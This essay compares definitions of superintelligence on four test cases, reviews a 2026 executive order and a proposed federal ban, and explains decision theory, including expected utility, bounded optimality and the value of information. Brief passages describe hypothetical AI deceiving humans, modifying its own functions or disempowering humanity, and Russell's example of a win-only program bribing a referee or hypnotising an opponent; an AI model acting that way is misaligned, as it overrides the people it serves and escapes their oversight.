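- AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does nothing else.
- A million copies of an AGI that performs exactly as well as the median adult on every task.
- A generalist that equals the best expert in every field and never does better.
- A mind with the abilities of a median adult that runs 10,000 times faster.

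| Definition | AlphaFold | A million median copies | Expert-level generalist | Faster median mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Bostrom (1998) | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Bostrom (2014) | No | Probably not | Only if "humans" means people in general | Yes, if an average intellect can be the starting point |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | No | Probably not | Depends on the reading | Probably not |
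| *From AGI to ASI* | No | No | No, but between AGI and ASI | No |

AlphaFold is not a superintelligence under any of the definitions, because they all require breadth. The million copies are harder to classify. They could proofread a national library in an afternoon, but they probably could not prove a theorem that the best mathematicians have failed to prove. In a year they would do a million years of work, five times as much as 20,000 experts do in ten years, but at the median level. Despite their numbers, they would do badly at tasks that need an expert, so they would not meet the standard of "virtually all tasks". Walmart already employs about two million people, and it is not considered a superintelligence.

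Large groups can sometimes make up for a lack of individual skill. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted over the internet on each move of a chess game against Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, and lost. In 2025 a crowd of more than 140,000 held Magnus Carlsen to a draw. But the crowds included many strong players, and the voters in 1999 had advice from young experts. A million people who had barely learned the rules would probably have lost both games.

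The phrase "more capable than any human at almost every problem" can mean two things, and the expert-level generalist fits only one of them. It is more capable than any individual person across almost all problems, since even a leading chemist would draw with it at chemistry and lose to it at law, medicine and translation. But if the phrase means outperforming the best person at each problem, the system doesn't qualify, because it only equals the best expert. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and places it between the paper's two main categories.

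The faster mind would have 10,000 years of thinking time in a year. It is hard to guess what an ordinary person could learn and discover in that long, because nobody has ever had that much time. By a simple count of hours, it would still do only a twentieth as much work as the 20,000 experts, although a single mind would spend no time coordinating with others.

Real systems are likely to combine these properties. Suppose a company runs 20,000 copies of the expert-level generalist at ten times human speed. In one year, they would do as much expert work as the imaginary group does in ten years. They would still have to do better than the group to qualify as an ASI, but they would be close. On this definition, more hardware could close most of the gap between an expert in everything and a superintelligence.

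### Advantages of being digital

*From AGI to ASI* lists six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. Digital minds can take in and put out information quickly, and today's language models can read several books in seconds. Digital minds can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once. Their working memory can be far larger than ours. They can move to a better computer, perhaps while running. Engineers can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned. The copies can share their experience directly, whereas people have to put theirs into words.

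The most important of these may be the ability to copy a trained mind, which Gubrud had also pointed out. A hospital that needed ten more surgeons could train one machine and run as many copies as it could afford. It could stop the copies when there was no work and start them again later without losing anything.

How many copies someone can afford depends on the supply of computing power. According to *From AGI to ASI*, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of 11.25 times, which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would make it possible to run ten billion copies for every one that runs today, which is more than one for each living person. Spending cannot grow that fast for ever, but the paper estimates that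 better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

These figures are extrapolated from past trends, and the researchers warn that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, or that companies may use most of the new supply for research. They still consider it unlikely that AI will stop improving at about the human level, at least if groups of AIs count. The argument is stronger for speed and numbers than for quality. Many copies of a mediocre lawyer do not equal a great one, and because the copies are identical, they may all misread the same clause.

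Being digital also has disadvantages. Analogue computation, which uses continuous physical quantities instead of zeros and ones, could in principle use less energy. The researchers also discuss a suggestion by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, that people think well partly because they communicate slowly. Since we can say only a little, we have to form compact ideas of how the world and other people work. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data may not need such ideas and so may not develop them. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human concepts, but the researchers say it is unclear whether this is enough.

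### Limits on any intelligence

The same researchers say that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Some limits come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so even an ASI could not send a question from Earth to Mars and get an answer in less than six minutes.

Experiments also take time. If doctors want to know how many patients survive five years after a new treatment, they have to wait five years. A system that thought a thousand times faster could design the trial and analyse the results almost at once, which might save a year or two. Simulation might replace some trials, but only where scientists already understand the biology well enough to trust the simulation. No system could finish a ten-year follow-up study in one year, as DeepMind's tenfold speed would require, so such tasks would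 have to be among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

Some facts have left no evidence. If somebody burned a letter a century ago without showing it to anyone, and no draft or reply survives, a superintelligence could at best guess what it contained. It might use the writer's habits and the events of that week to guess better than a historian would. The theoretical agent AIXI makes this limit precise by setting the bounds on how much any system could learn from a given amount of data.

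Computation itself has limits. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of breaking a code by testing every key, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle a key only about ten bits longer in the same time. A cleverer method can sometimes avoid the search, and a superintelligence might be good at finding one. Most mathematicians believe that many hard problems have no fast general method, though nobody has proved it.

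### Does intelligence have a scale?

All these definitions assume that "far above" makes sense. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, disputed this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that mice, humans and superintelligences cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which is beyond most people, yet we don't consider squirrels more intelligent than people. Without a common scale, Kelly argued, "smarter than humans" means nothing.

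The usual reply is that a system can be better than people on every dimension, so nobody needs to combine the dimensions into one score. If it is better than we are at proving theorems, comforting the bereaved and everything else, it comes out ahead however much weight we give to each. A few exceptions change this only if they carry a lot of weight. Suppose a system scores 100 on 97 of 100 tasks and zero on the other three, while a person scores 50 on all of them. The person comes out ahead only if those three tasks carry more than half of the total weight.

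That answers the objection to ASI, because the definitions require superiority in almost every field. It does not help with systems that have jagged profiles, as all current systems do. If one system is better at law and another at medicine, which is more intelligent depends on how much each field counts. Kelly is also right about claims that a machine is "twice as intelligent" as a person, since intelligence has no agreed unit. DeepMind's comparison avoids this problem by measuring the margin in people and years. An advantage over 20,000 experts working for ten years has a definite meaning without such a unit, although it may mean far more in engineering than in poetry.

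### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order's stated reason, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that current technology far exceeds what people had in mind when they coined the older term. A week earlier, Trump had said that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

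The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" doesn't compare machines with people. As quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it covers the technologies that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Under that statute, these are machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people define. An email spam filter and all four test cases fit that description. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

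A more substantial definition may follow. *What's In A Name?* (2026), published by the law firm Arnold & Porter on 2 November, explains that the president's science adviser has until late November to propose legislative wording for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The proposal must address whether to modify, extend or replace the existing definition of AI. The order does not say whether the government will publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute. Until then, the order imposes no duties on companies and no penalties.

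The new usage has already caused confusion. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump as saying at the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was talking about AI in general, apparently unaware that the word had a specific meaning among AI researchers. Representative Greg Casar, who was talking about machines beyond human control, replied that Trump wanted to encourage something experts warned could kill countless people.

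### A ban on superintelligence

Casar was promoting his own bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September 2026. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, Sanders had announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

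The sponsors have published two different descriptions of what the bill would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. By this standard, a median-level AGI is a superintelligence, so a ban on ASI would also ban AGI.

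The definition in their press release of 23 September is narrower. Common Dreams quotes it as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. Under this wording, a system that only matches people is not a superintelligence, and one that exceeds them must do so in most domains, not just a broad range. These are the sponsors' descriptions, and a court would apply the wording of the statute. The Associated Press, which saw the bill before its launch, gives a slightly different description in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), where the system is able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

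Here is how the four test cases fare under each legal wording:

| Wording | AlphaFold | A million median copies | Expert-level generalist | Faster median mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, one-page summary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Press release of 23 September | No | Only if together they have the power to disempower humanity | Yes against people in general, no against the best experts | Yes, if speed counts as performance |

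The press release's definition does not specify which humans it means or how far a system must exceed them. If it means typical adults, a system that was slightly better than them in 51 per cent of domains would be illegal. The expert-level generalist would be legal if the definition means the best expert in each field, even though it would be more widely skilled than anyone who has ever lived. People could go to prison for up to 20 years for breaking this law, so it should not leave that choice to a judge.

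Unlike the definitions of Good, Bostrom and DeepMind, the test of power doesn't require breadth. A narrow system that could only design and spread a lethal virus might be able to destroy humanity. A system could also be far better than every expert at every task but lack the means to disempower anyone, perhaps because it ran on a single isolated computer. It would still be illegal, because meeting either part of the definition is enough. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the test of power is more relevant than a comparison of cognitive performance, but nobody can safely carry it out, so regulators would have to infer the result from tests of lesser abilities.

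The sponsors seem to have anticipated this. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Each is easier to test for than the ability to disempower humanity. But almost any current chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so unless the bill defines deception narrowly, this part of the ban could cover far more systems than the part about superintelligence. According to Congress Docket's summary, the definition of ASI in an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, mentions the ability to operate autonomously for long periods as well as superhuman cognitive performance.

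A ban on developing superintelligence also has a timing problem. Companies learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, and by then they may already have built what the law forbids. Roll Call reports that the bill would require firms to submit their plans to the new department before development begins. Officials would then have to judge from the plan alone whether the system would exceed human performance across most domains.

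## What makes one decision better than another

Definitions of AGI and ASI rank systems by how well they perform tasks. Judging Stuart Russell's prediction that machines will make better decisions than people requires a way to rank decisions, which are harder to score than task performance. A sensible decision can have a worse result than a reckless one, so the result alone doesn't show how good the decision was.

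### Russell's criterion

Russell (2014) equated the quality of a decision with its expected utility in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by a stated objective, and Russell presumed that a human designer would specify it. In slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he wrote that "one need assume only competent decision making", not that machines turn malevolent, to see a danger from AI.

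Russell later used this standard to define intelligence. In his book *Human Compatible* and in the lecture slides *The Future of AI*, people and machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. The slides give "we will fail in AI" as the only alternative to machines eventually making better decisions than people. For Russell, the prediction is therefore close to a statement of the field's goal, though it could still be false because the field might fail.

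As a formula, expected utility is a weighted average:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, e) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o

- a is the action.
- e is the evidence available when someone chooses.
- P(o | a, e) is the probability of outcome o if they take action a, given that evidence.
- U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

This leads to the rule in Russell and Song's lecture slides, *Rational Decisions*, that a rational agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility "given its knowledge".

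### A treatment decision

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a patient has a disease, and a doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient now. The treatment's side effects make a healthy patient slightly worse off, but an ill patient does much better with treatment than without it.

| Action | Utility if ill (0.3) | Utility if healthy (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87 |
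| Do not treat | 40 | 100 | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82 |

Compared with not treating, treating gains 40 points if the patient is ill and loses 10 if not, so it is the better decision whenever the probability of disease is above 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, treating is better by 5 points on average, even though seven in ten treated patients turn out not to have needed it.

Other rules ignore some of this information. A doctor who considered only the most likely outcome would leave the patient untreated, because the patient is probably healthy. A doctor who considered only the worst outcome would treat the patient even if the chance of disease were one in a thousand. One reason for using expected utility, according to the textbook chapter *Risk*, is that a good rule should take account of every possible outcome and give more weight to the more likely ones.

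The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If untreated illness had a utility of 60 instead of 40, it would still be the worst of the four outcomes, but not treating would be worth 88 and beat treating. Doubling all the utilities or adding 50 to each would not change which choice is better, as *Utilities*, a set of course slides from Montana Tech, explains. The slides mention the quality-adjusted life year, a scale doctors use for serious decisions, which counts both how long a patient lives and in what state of health.

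According to the slides, an agent can also be perfectly rational without calculating any utilities. It can play noughts and crosses perfectly by using a table that lists the right move for every position. An experienced doctor who treats patients by instinct can likewise make the best decision, and an evaluator can score her choice without knowing how she reached it.

### Good decisions and good luck

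A patient who suffers the side effects and then learns that he was healthy may feel that the doctor made a mistake. The textbook chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* gives a starker example, in which an infant dies after receiving a vaccination that a doctor recommended. The recommendation was wrong in the sense that another choice would have turned out better, but it was still right if the evidence at the time favoured vaccination.

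Luck matters less as the number of decisions grows. In the treatment example, not treating has a 70% chance of turning out better for a single patient. With ten patients, treating none has about a 15% chance of producing a higher total than treating all. With a hundred patients, the chance is about 1%. A single result is therefore weak evidence of how good a decision-maker is, but a long record can be strong evidence.

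Sometimes the best decision is one that is certain to turn out worse than an alternative. *Modelling Rational Agents* uses a well-known puzzle, the Miners Problem, in which a flood is coming and trapped miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Rescuers don't know which, and they can block only one shaft. If they block the right one, everybody survives. If they block the wrong one, everybody dies. If they block neither, one miner dies. With ten miners and equal chances, blocking either shaft saves five people on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Blocking neither is clearly the best decision, although the rescuers know in advance that blocking the right shaft would have saved one more person.

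### Three ways to compare a machine with a person

Suppose the doctor and a machine read the same file, which supports a probability of 0.3. The machine recommends treatment and the doctor does not. The machine's decision is better by 5 points, and since both had the same information, the difference comes from how they used it.

Suppose that only the machine has the patient's records from another hospital, and that these lower the probability of disease to 0.1. Not treating is now worth 94 and treating is worth 89. The doctor, who still thinks the probability is 0.3, treats the patient. She made the best choice she could with what she knew, but the machine's decision not to treat is better. With the records, she could do equally well.

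Both comparisons are useful. A medical school that wants to know whether its students reason well should give them the same information as the machine. A patient deciding whose advice to follow cares how good the advice is, whatever the reason. Russell counts access to more information among the machine's advantages, so his prediction is about the second kind of comparison and could come true even if machines reasoned no better than people.

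A third possibility is to compare each decision with what would have been best in hindsight. Someone who knew which patients were ill would treat only those, for an average utility of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. Nobody can reach that average with the information in the file, so falling 7 points short doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

Hindsight can also rank decision-makers wrongly. If an evaluator calls a decision correct whenever it turned out best for that patient, a doctor who treats everyone is correct 30% of the time and one who treats nobody 70% of the time. Yet the first doctor's patients do better on average. If some mistakes do much more harm than others, a study that reports only the percentage of correct decisions may therefore make the worse decision-maker look better.

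### Whose probabilities count

Rational choice does not require an agent to know everything. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), note that the classical theory calculates expected utility from the agent's own beliefs. This works well as advice to the agent, who has no other beliefs to use, but badly as a way to compare agents. A doctor who was convinced, against the evidence, that the probability of disease was only 0.05 would value not treating at 97 and treating at 89.5, so sending the patient home would be an excellent decision by her own beliefs.

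A fair comparison has to judge both parties by the same probabilities, which should reflect the evidence. When Russell and Subramanian measure an agent's performance, they use the designer's probabilities for the situations it may face. In medicine, an evaluator could estimate the probability of a disease by counting how many of a large number of similar patients had it.

The evaluator can also check the decision-maker's own probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 30% of patients given a 0.3 probability of illness turn out to be ill. Calibration is necessary for good forecasts but does not make them informative. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill. A doctor gives every patient a probability of 0.3. A machine gives 40 patients a probability of 0.6, and 24 of them are ill. It gives the other 60 a probability of 0.1, and 6 of them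 are ill. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the machine is much better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

The Brier score reflects this difference. For each patient, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) from the forecast and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all patients, and lower is better. The doctor scores 0.21 and the machine 0.15. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

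Here the better forecasts also lead to better decisions. The doctor treats everyone, and the average utility is 87. The machine treats only the 40 patients with the higher probability, which raises the average to 90.

These methods need many similar cases. A government deciding whether to close its borders at the start of a new kind of epidemic will make that decision once. Its advisers' record on other forecasts is some evidence of how much to trust them, but nobody can work out how often such decisions succeed.

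### The best decision in the time available

A decision can also suffer because the best action takes too long to work out. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would always find the right move eventually but might take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose on the clock in a tournament. Russell (2017) writes in *Defining Intelligence* that "we can't even maximize utility" on a chessboard.

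I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine, suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should take into account the time and effort that thinking takes. It would choose how much to think as well as what to do. But working out the ideal amount of thought also requires calculation, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

Russell concluded that it makes no sense to ask which action an agent should take if the agent cannot work out the answer in time. He and Subramanian therefore rank programs instead of actions. A computer with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do best on that computer. They call such a program bounded-optimal:

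l* = the program l, among all those that can run on M, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, E is the set of situations it may face, with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running program l on that machine in those situations. V accounts for any utility lost through delay.

Their practical example is a mail-sorting machine that has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Their simpler example shows how a time limit affects which procedure a machine should use. One procedure takes 2 seconds and produces decisions worth 0.2 on average, a second takes 5 seconds for decisions worth 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds for decisions worth 0.7. If the machine has exactly 6 seconds, it should run the second procedure, because the third will not finish in time.

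If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the seven-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. Using it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the five-second procedure. The five-second procedure is therefore the better choice of the two, even though the seven-second procedure makes the best decisions when it has time to finish.

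Bounded optimality allows a more generous view of human error. Russell notes that many researchers now see apparent mistakes as what we should expect from a mental program well designed for limited human hardware. In his TED talk, he gives the example of Lee Sedol, who made a move that lost him a game of Go even though he didn't want to lose.

But limited resources can excuse a poor decision without making it any better. A surgeon with one minute before an operation may reach the best decision that a human brain can reach in that time. A badly written program on a very fast computer may still make a better one, even if it falls far short of what its hardware allows. Bounded optimality measures how well each agent uses its resources, but to find out whose decision is better, we still have to compare the expected utilities of the two decisions.

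### Recognising a better decision-maker

If a machine makes better decisions than any person, people may be unable to check its reasoning. Russell asked in his slides whether verifying that an agent makes decisions of a certain quality is easier than making decisions of that quality. It sometimes is, as in chess, where a beginner can see who won.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* examines what a weak chess player believes when he thinks Garry Kasparov is better than another grandmaster. The weak player cannot tell their moves apart, and would predict the same move for either of them, the one that looked best to him. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, and his belief is false if Kasparov keeps losing.

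Nobody can predict all the moves of a player much stronger than themselves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that anyone who knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that Deep Blue's own programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

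Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency turns this into a standard for comparing an agent with an observer. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. This has two parts:

- **Epistemic efficiency** concerns beliefs. You cannot predict that the agent's estimates will be too high or too low. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. If you could work that out, so could it, and it would correct the estimate.
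- **Instrumental efficiency** concerns actions. By the agent's own preferences, its strategy is always at least as good as the best one you can think of.

Share prices are roughly efficient in the first sense. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall over the next month. Companies are not efficient in the second sense. A company may persist with a mistake for years while outsiders can see it, and its share price may jump when it dismisses the chief executive responsible.

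A chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If one of its moves looks foolish to him, he should conclude that he has missed something. According to Arbital, chess programs were not instrumentally efficient relative to the best human players, who might still find a better move than a program that would easily beat them.

Efficiency is therefore a higher standard than making better decisions on average. Suppose a machine gets better results than doctors over thousands of patients but regularly overestimates the risk of heart disease in athletes. A nurse who knows this can predict the error, so the machine is not efficient relative to her, and she should sometimes overrule it. The machine could still meet Russell's criterion. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that little of importance changes when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, since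 it may be economically valuable or dangerous well before that. This seems right, but to decide whether a person should ever override the machine, we need to know whether it is efficient, not just how well it does on average.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* proposes a related test that needs no outside observer: a program that estimates mathematical quantities should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected them.

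People should not assume that a system is efficient without good evidence, or they will mistake its blunders for brilliance. In chess the evidence comes quickly because each game produces a clear result. In other fields people may not understand even a finished solution. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to somebody from the 11th century who could not follow the plans for a modern air conditioner but would notice that the room had become cooler. A pension reform may take 40 years to show whether it worked, and by then its designers will have made many other decisions that nobody could check.

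### Values that do not fit one scale

Expected utility requires a single number for each outcome, but some people doubt that all values can be compared in this way. Suppose a singer has a tumour in her throat. Surgery would probably give her more years of life than radiotherapy, but it would ruin her voice and radiotherapy would not. She may be unable to say that either future is better, without considering them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, one extra week of life after surgery should be enough to make her prefer surgery, but she may still be undecided.

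The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes between expected utility as a theory of how people should choose and as a description of how they do choose. The singer's case challenges the theory of how people should choose. The usual defence of that theory is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* explains. If a person's preferences follow certain rules, or axioms, we can describe her choices as maximising expected utility. The singer's preferences break one of these axioms, completeness, which requires her either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them.

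Defenders also argue that people who break the axioms can lose out by their own standards. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins with circular preferences. Someone who has B, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B. She ends up with B again and less money.

This is a good argument against circular preferences, but the singer's preferences are not circular. She could still make a bad series of exchanges, giving up surgery for radiotherapy and then radiotherapy for a slightly worse form of surgery, which she likes less than the original. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down, without deciding how many years her voice is worth. The argument therefore does not show that she must put everything on one scale.

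Russell's criterion can still be useful when people cannot agree on exact utilities. In the treatment example, treating is better as long as the utility of untreated illness is below about 57. Two people who put it at 20 and 50 disagree about how bad the illness is but should agree on treatment. If reasonable values run from 40 to 70, the answer depends on which value is used. A machine can therefore make better decisions than people when every reasonable way of weighing the outcomes favours its choice. When reasonable weightings conflict, nobody can call its decision better without first choosing the weights.

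### Options that nobody listed

The formula compares only the actions that someone has already listed. Much of the skill in making decisions is in thinking of a good option or noticing that the problem is different from what it seemed. Suppose a second doctor thinks of a milder drug, with a utility of 70 if the patient is ill and 98 if healthy. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 98 = 89.6, so her decision is better than that of a machine that compared the original two options perfectly and chose treatment, with an expected utility of 87.

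This is a serious objection to any test that gives a machine a list of choices and scores only which one it picks. It is less damaging to Russell's criterion, because expected utility applies to anything an agent does, including actions nobody listed. Russell and Subramanian score an agent by its effects on its surroundings and make no assumptions about how it finds its actions. Arbital's standard also explicitly covers invention, since an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to people only if it can consider every useful strategy that they can.

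The objection does show how much Russell's prediction requires. The rules of Go determine every legal move, so AlphaGo never had to invent a new kind of move. The head of a failing school has no fixed set of options. She may decide that the problem is the bus timetable rather than the teaching, and being right about that may matter more than comparing teaching methods carefully.

A wider range of options can also make a decision worse if the objective is wrong. In an interview with Alex Woodson (2020), Russell said that chess programs never think of bribing the referee or hypnotising their opponent because they are not clever enough. A program that could generate such options, and whose only objective was to win, might well choose one of them.

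## Weighing more information

Russell expects machines to make better decisions partly because they will have read more than any person could. A theorem shows that extra information helps, on average, if the decision-maker meets certain conditions. People and machines often don't meet them, and more information can then make their decisions worse.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything he knows about the race, and not just the fact that the champion jockey is riding. Either way, he can work out a probability that is correct for the evidence he used. I. J. Good answered in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) by proving that if someone updates correctly and then chooses the best action, free information never lowers his expected utility, as calculated before he receives it.

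The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, as Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, in a note published sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

The proof compares two ways of choosing. A doctor who decides before seeing a test result has to take one action whatever the result would have been. If she waits, she can plan one action for a positive result and another for a negative one. She could still plan the same action for both, so waiting gives her all her old plans and some new ones. Her best plan is therefore at least as good as before, and it is better if some possible result would change her choice. In symbols:

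Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e), summed over every possible result e

Here P(e) is the probability of result e, EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action a after that result, and "max" picks the best action. On the left, she picks the best action for each result and takes the average. On the right, she must pick a single action for all results. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can choose the best tax system for each state will do at least as well overall as one that must choose a single system for the whole country.

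### What a test is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. In the earlier treatment example, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness is above 20%. Her patient has a 30% chance of being ill, so her best choice is to treat him, which has an expected utility of 87. Suppose she can first order a free test that is positive for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 80% of healthy ones (its specificity).

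| Result | Share of patients | Probability of illness | Value of treating | Value of not treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41% | 0.66 | 83.4 | 60.5 |
| Negative | 59% | 0.05 | 89.5 | 96.9 |

She should treat after a positive result and not after a negative one, which gives an expected utility of 0.41 × 83.4 + 0.59 × 96.9 = 91.4. The test is therefore worth 4.4 points. Perfect knowledge would raise the expected utility to 94, so no test for this illness can be worth more than 7 points.

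The test still harms some patients. Of every hundred, 56 are healthy and each avoid a 10-point loss from side effects, but 3 are ill and each miss a treatment worth 40 points. The net gain is 440 points, or 4.4 per patient. Good's theorem applies to this average and does not guarantee that any particular patient will benefit.

A test can be more accurate than chance and still not improve a decision. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, a negative result would lower the probability of illness only to 0.22, and the doctor should still treat the patient. If she instead withheld treatment after a negative result, her average would be 86.4, slightly worse than without the test.

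The value of information also depends on what the doctor already knows. A second, independent test as good as the first would add only 0.04 points, because when the two tests disagree, the probability of illness is 0.19, which is so close to 0.2 that the two choices are about equally good. A third test would add about 1.5 points, because the doctor could then follow the majority.

### Comparing sources

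Which of two sources is better can depend on the decision. Suppose a second test detects only 70% of ill patients but gives a false alarm for just 1% of healthy ones. For the treatment decision it is worth 3.3 points, less than the first test's 4.4. But suppose the doctor is considering an operation that gains an ill patient 10 points and loses a healthy one 40, so she should operate only if the probability of illness is above 0.8. A positive result on the first test raises that probability to only 0.66, so the test is worth nothing here. A positive result on the second test raises it to 0.97, so she would operate, and the test is worth 1.8 points.

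The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such reversals are impossible. In his *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), one source is more informative than another if, for every possible decision, it lets people achieve anything they could achieve with the other. This is true exactly when somebody with the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise, which economists call garbling. In 1951 Blackwell proved the full equivalence only for cases with two possible states, such as ill and healthy. He published the general theorem in 1953.

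Suppose a clerk copies the results of the first test and gets one in ten wrong at random. A doctor who sees only the copy has an expected utility of 90.0 instead of 91.4. The copy may be as useful as the original for some decisions, but it is never more useful.

Kim and Obara (2024) note in *Weighted Garbling* that Blackwell's ordering does not rank many pairs of sources. Their looser ordering requires only that the better source is worth at least some fixed fraction of the other for every decision. For example, a scanner that gives no reading half the time, but otherwise makes fewer errors of both kinds than a blood test, is always worth at least half as much as the blood test. Even this ordering does not rank the doctor's two tests, because each is worth nothing for some decision where the other is useful.

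Under Blackwell's ordering, a machine that knew everything a doctor knows, and more, would be at least as well informed as the doctor for every decision. But if the machine has read every file and only the doctor has met the patient, the ordering may not rank either above the other.

### When information makes a decision worse

If the first test costs the equivalent of 5 points, the doctor should not order it, because the result is worth only 4.4. Good's theorem covers only free information, and Ahmed and Salow count time and missed opportunities as costs, along with money. A machine can reduce the time it takes to read a medical file, but it still has to wait for a laboratory to grow a culture.

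Finding something out can also change the situation. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography unless she already knew who the villain was. So she has good reason to refuse a free plot summary before choosing between the books.

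The proof assumes that people will draw the right conclusions from what they learn, and that they know they will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner would do better without the experiment. The doctor who followed the weak test's result also drew the wrong conclusion from new information, but in a more ordinary way.

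Ahmed and Salow argue that information can hurt even someone who reasons correctly. Their example is a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in 60 directions. An observer can judge its position only to within one place. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, she should refuse both. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would make the losing bet in the same way wherever the hand pointed.

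One objection is that she would probably think the middle position most likely and so bet correctly. Ahmed and Salow also accept that philosophers disagree about what she learns by looking, so the example is weaker evidence against the theorem than the simpler failures are.

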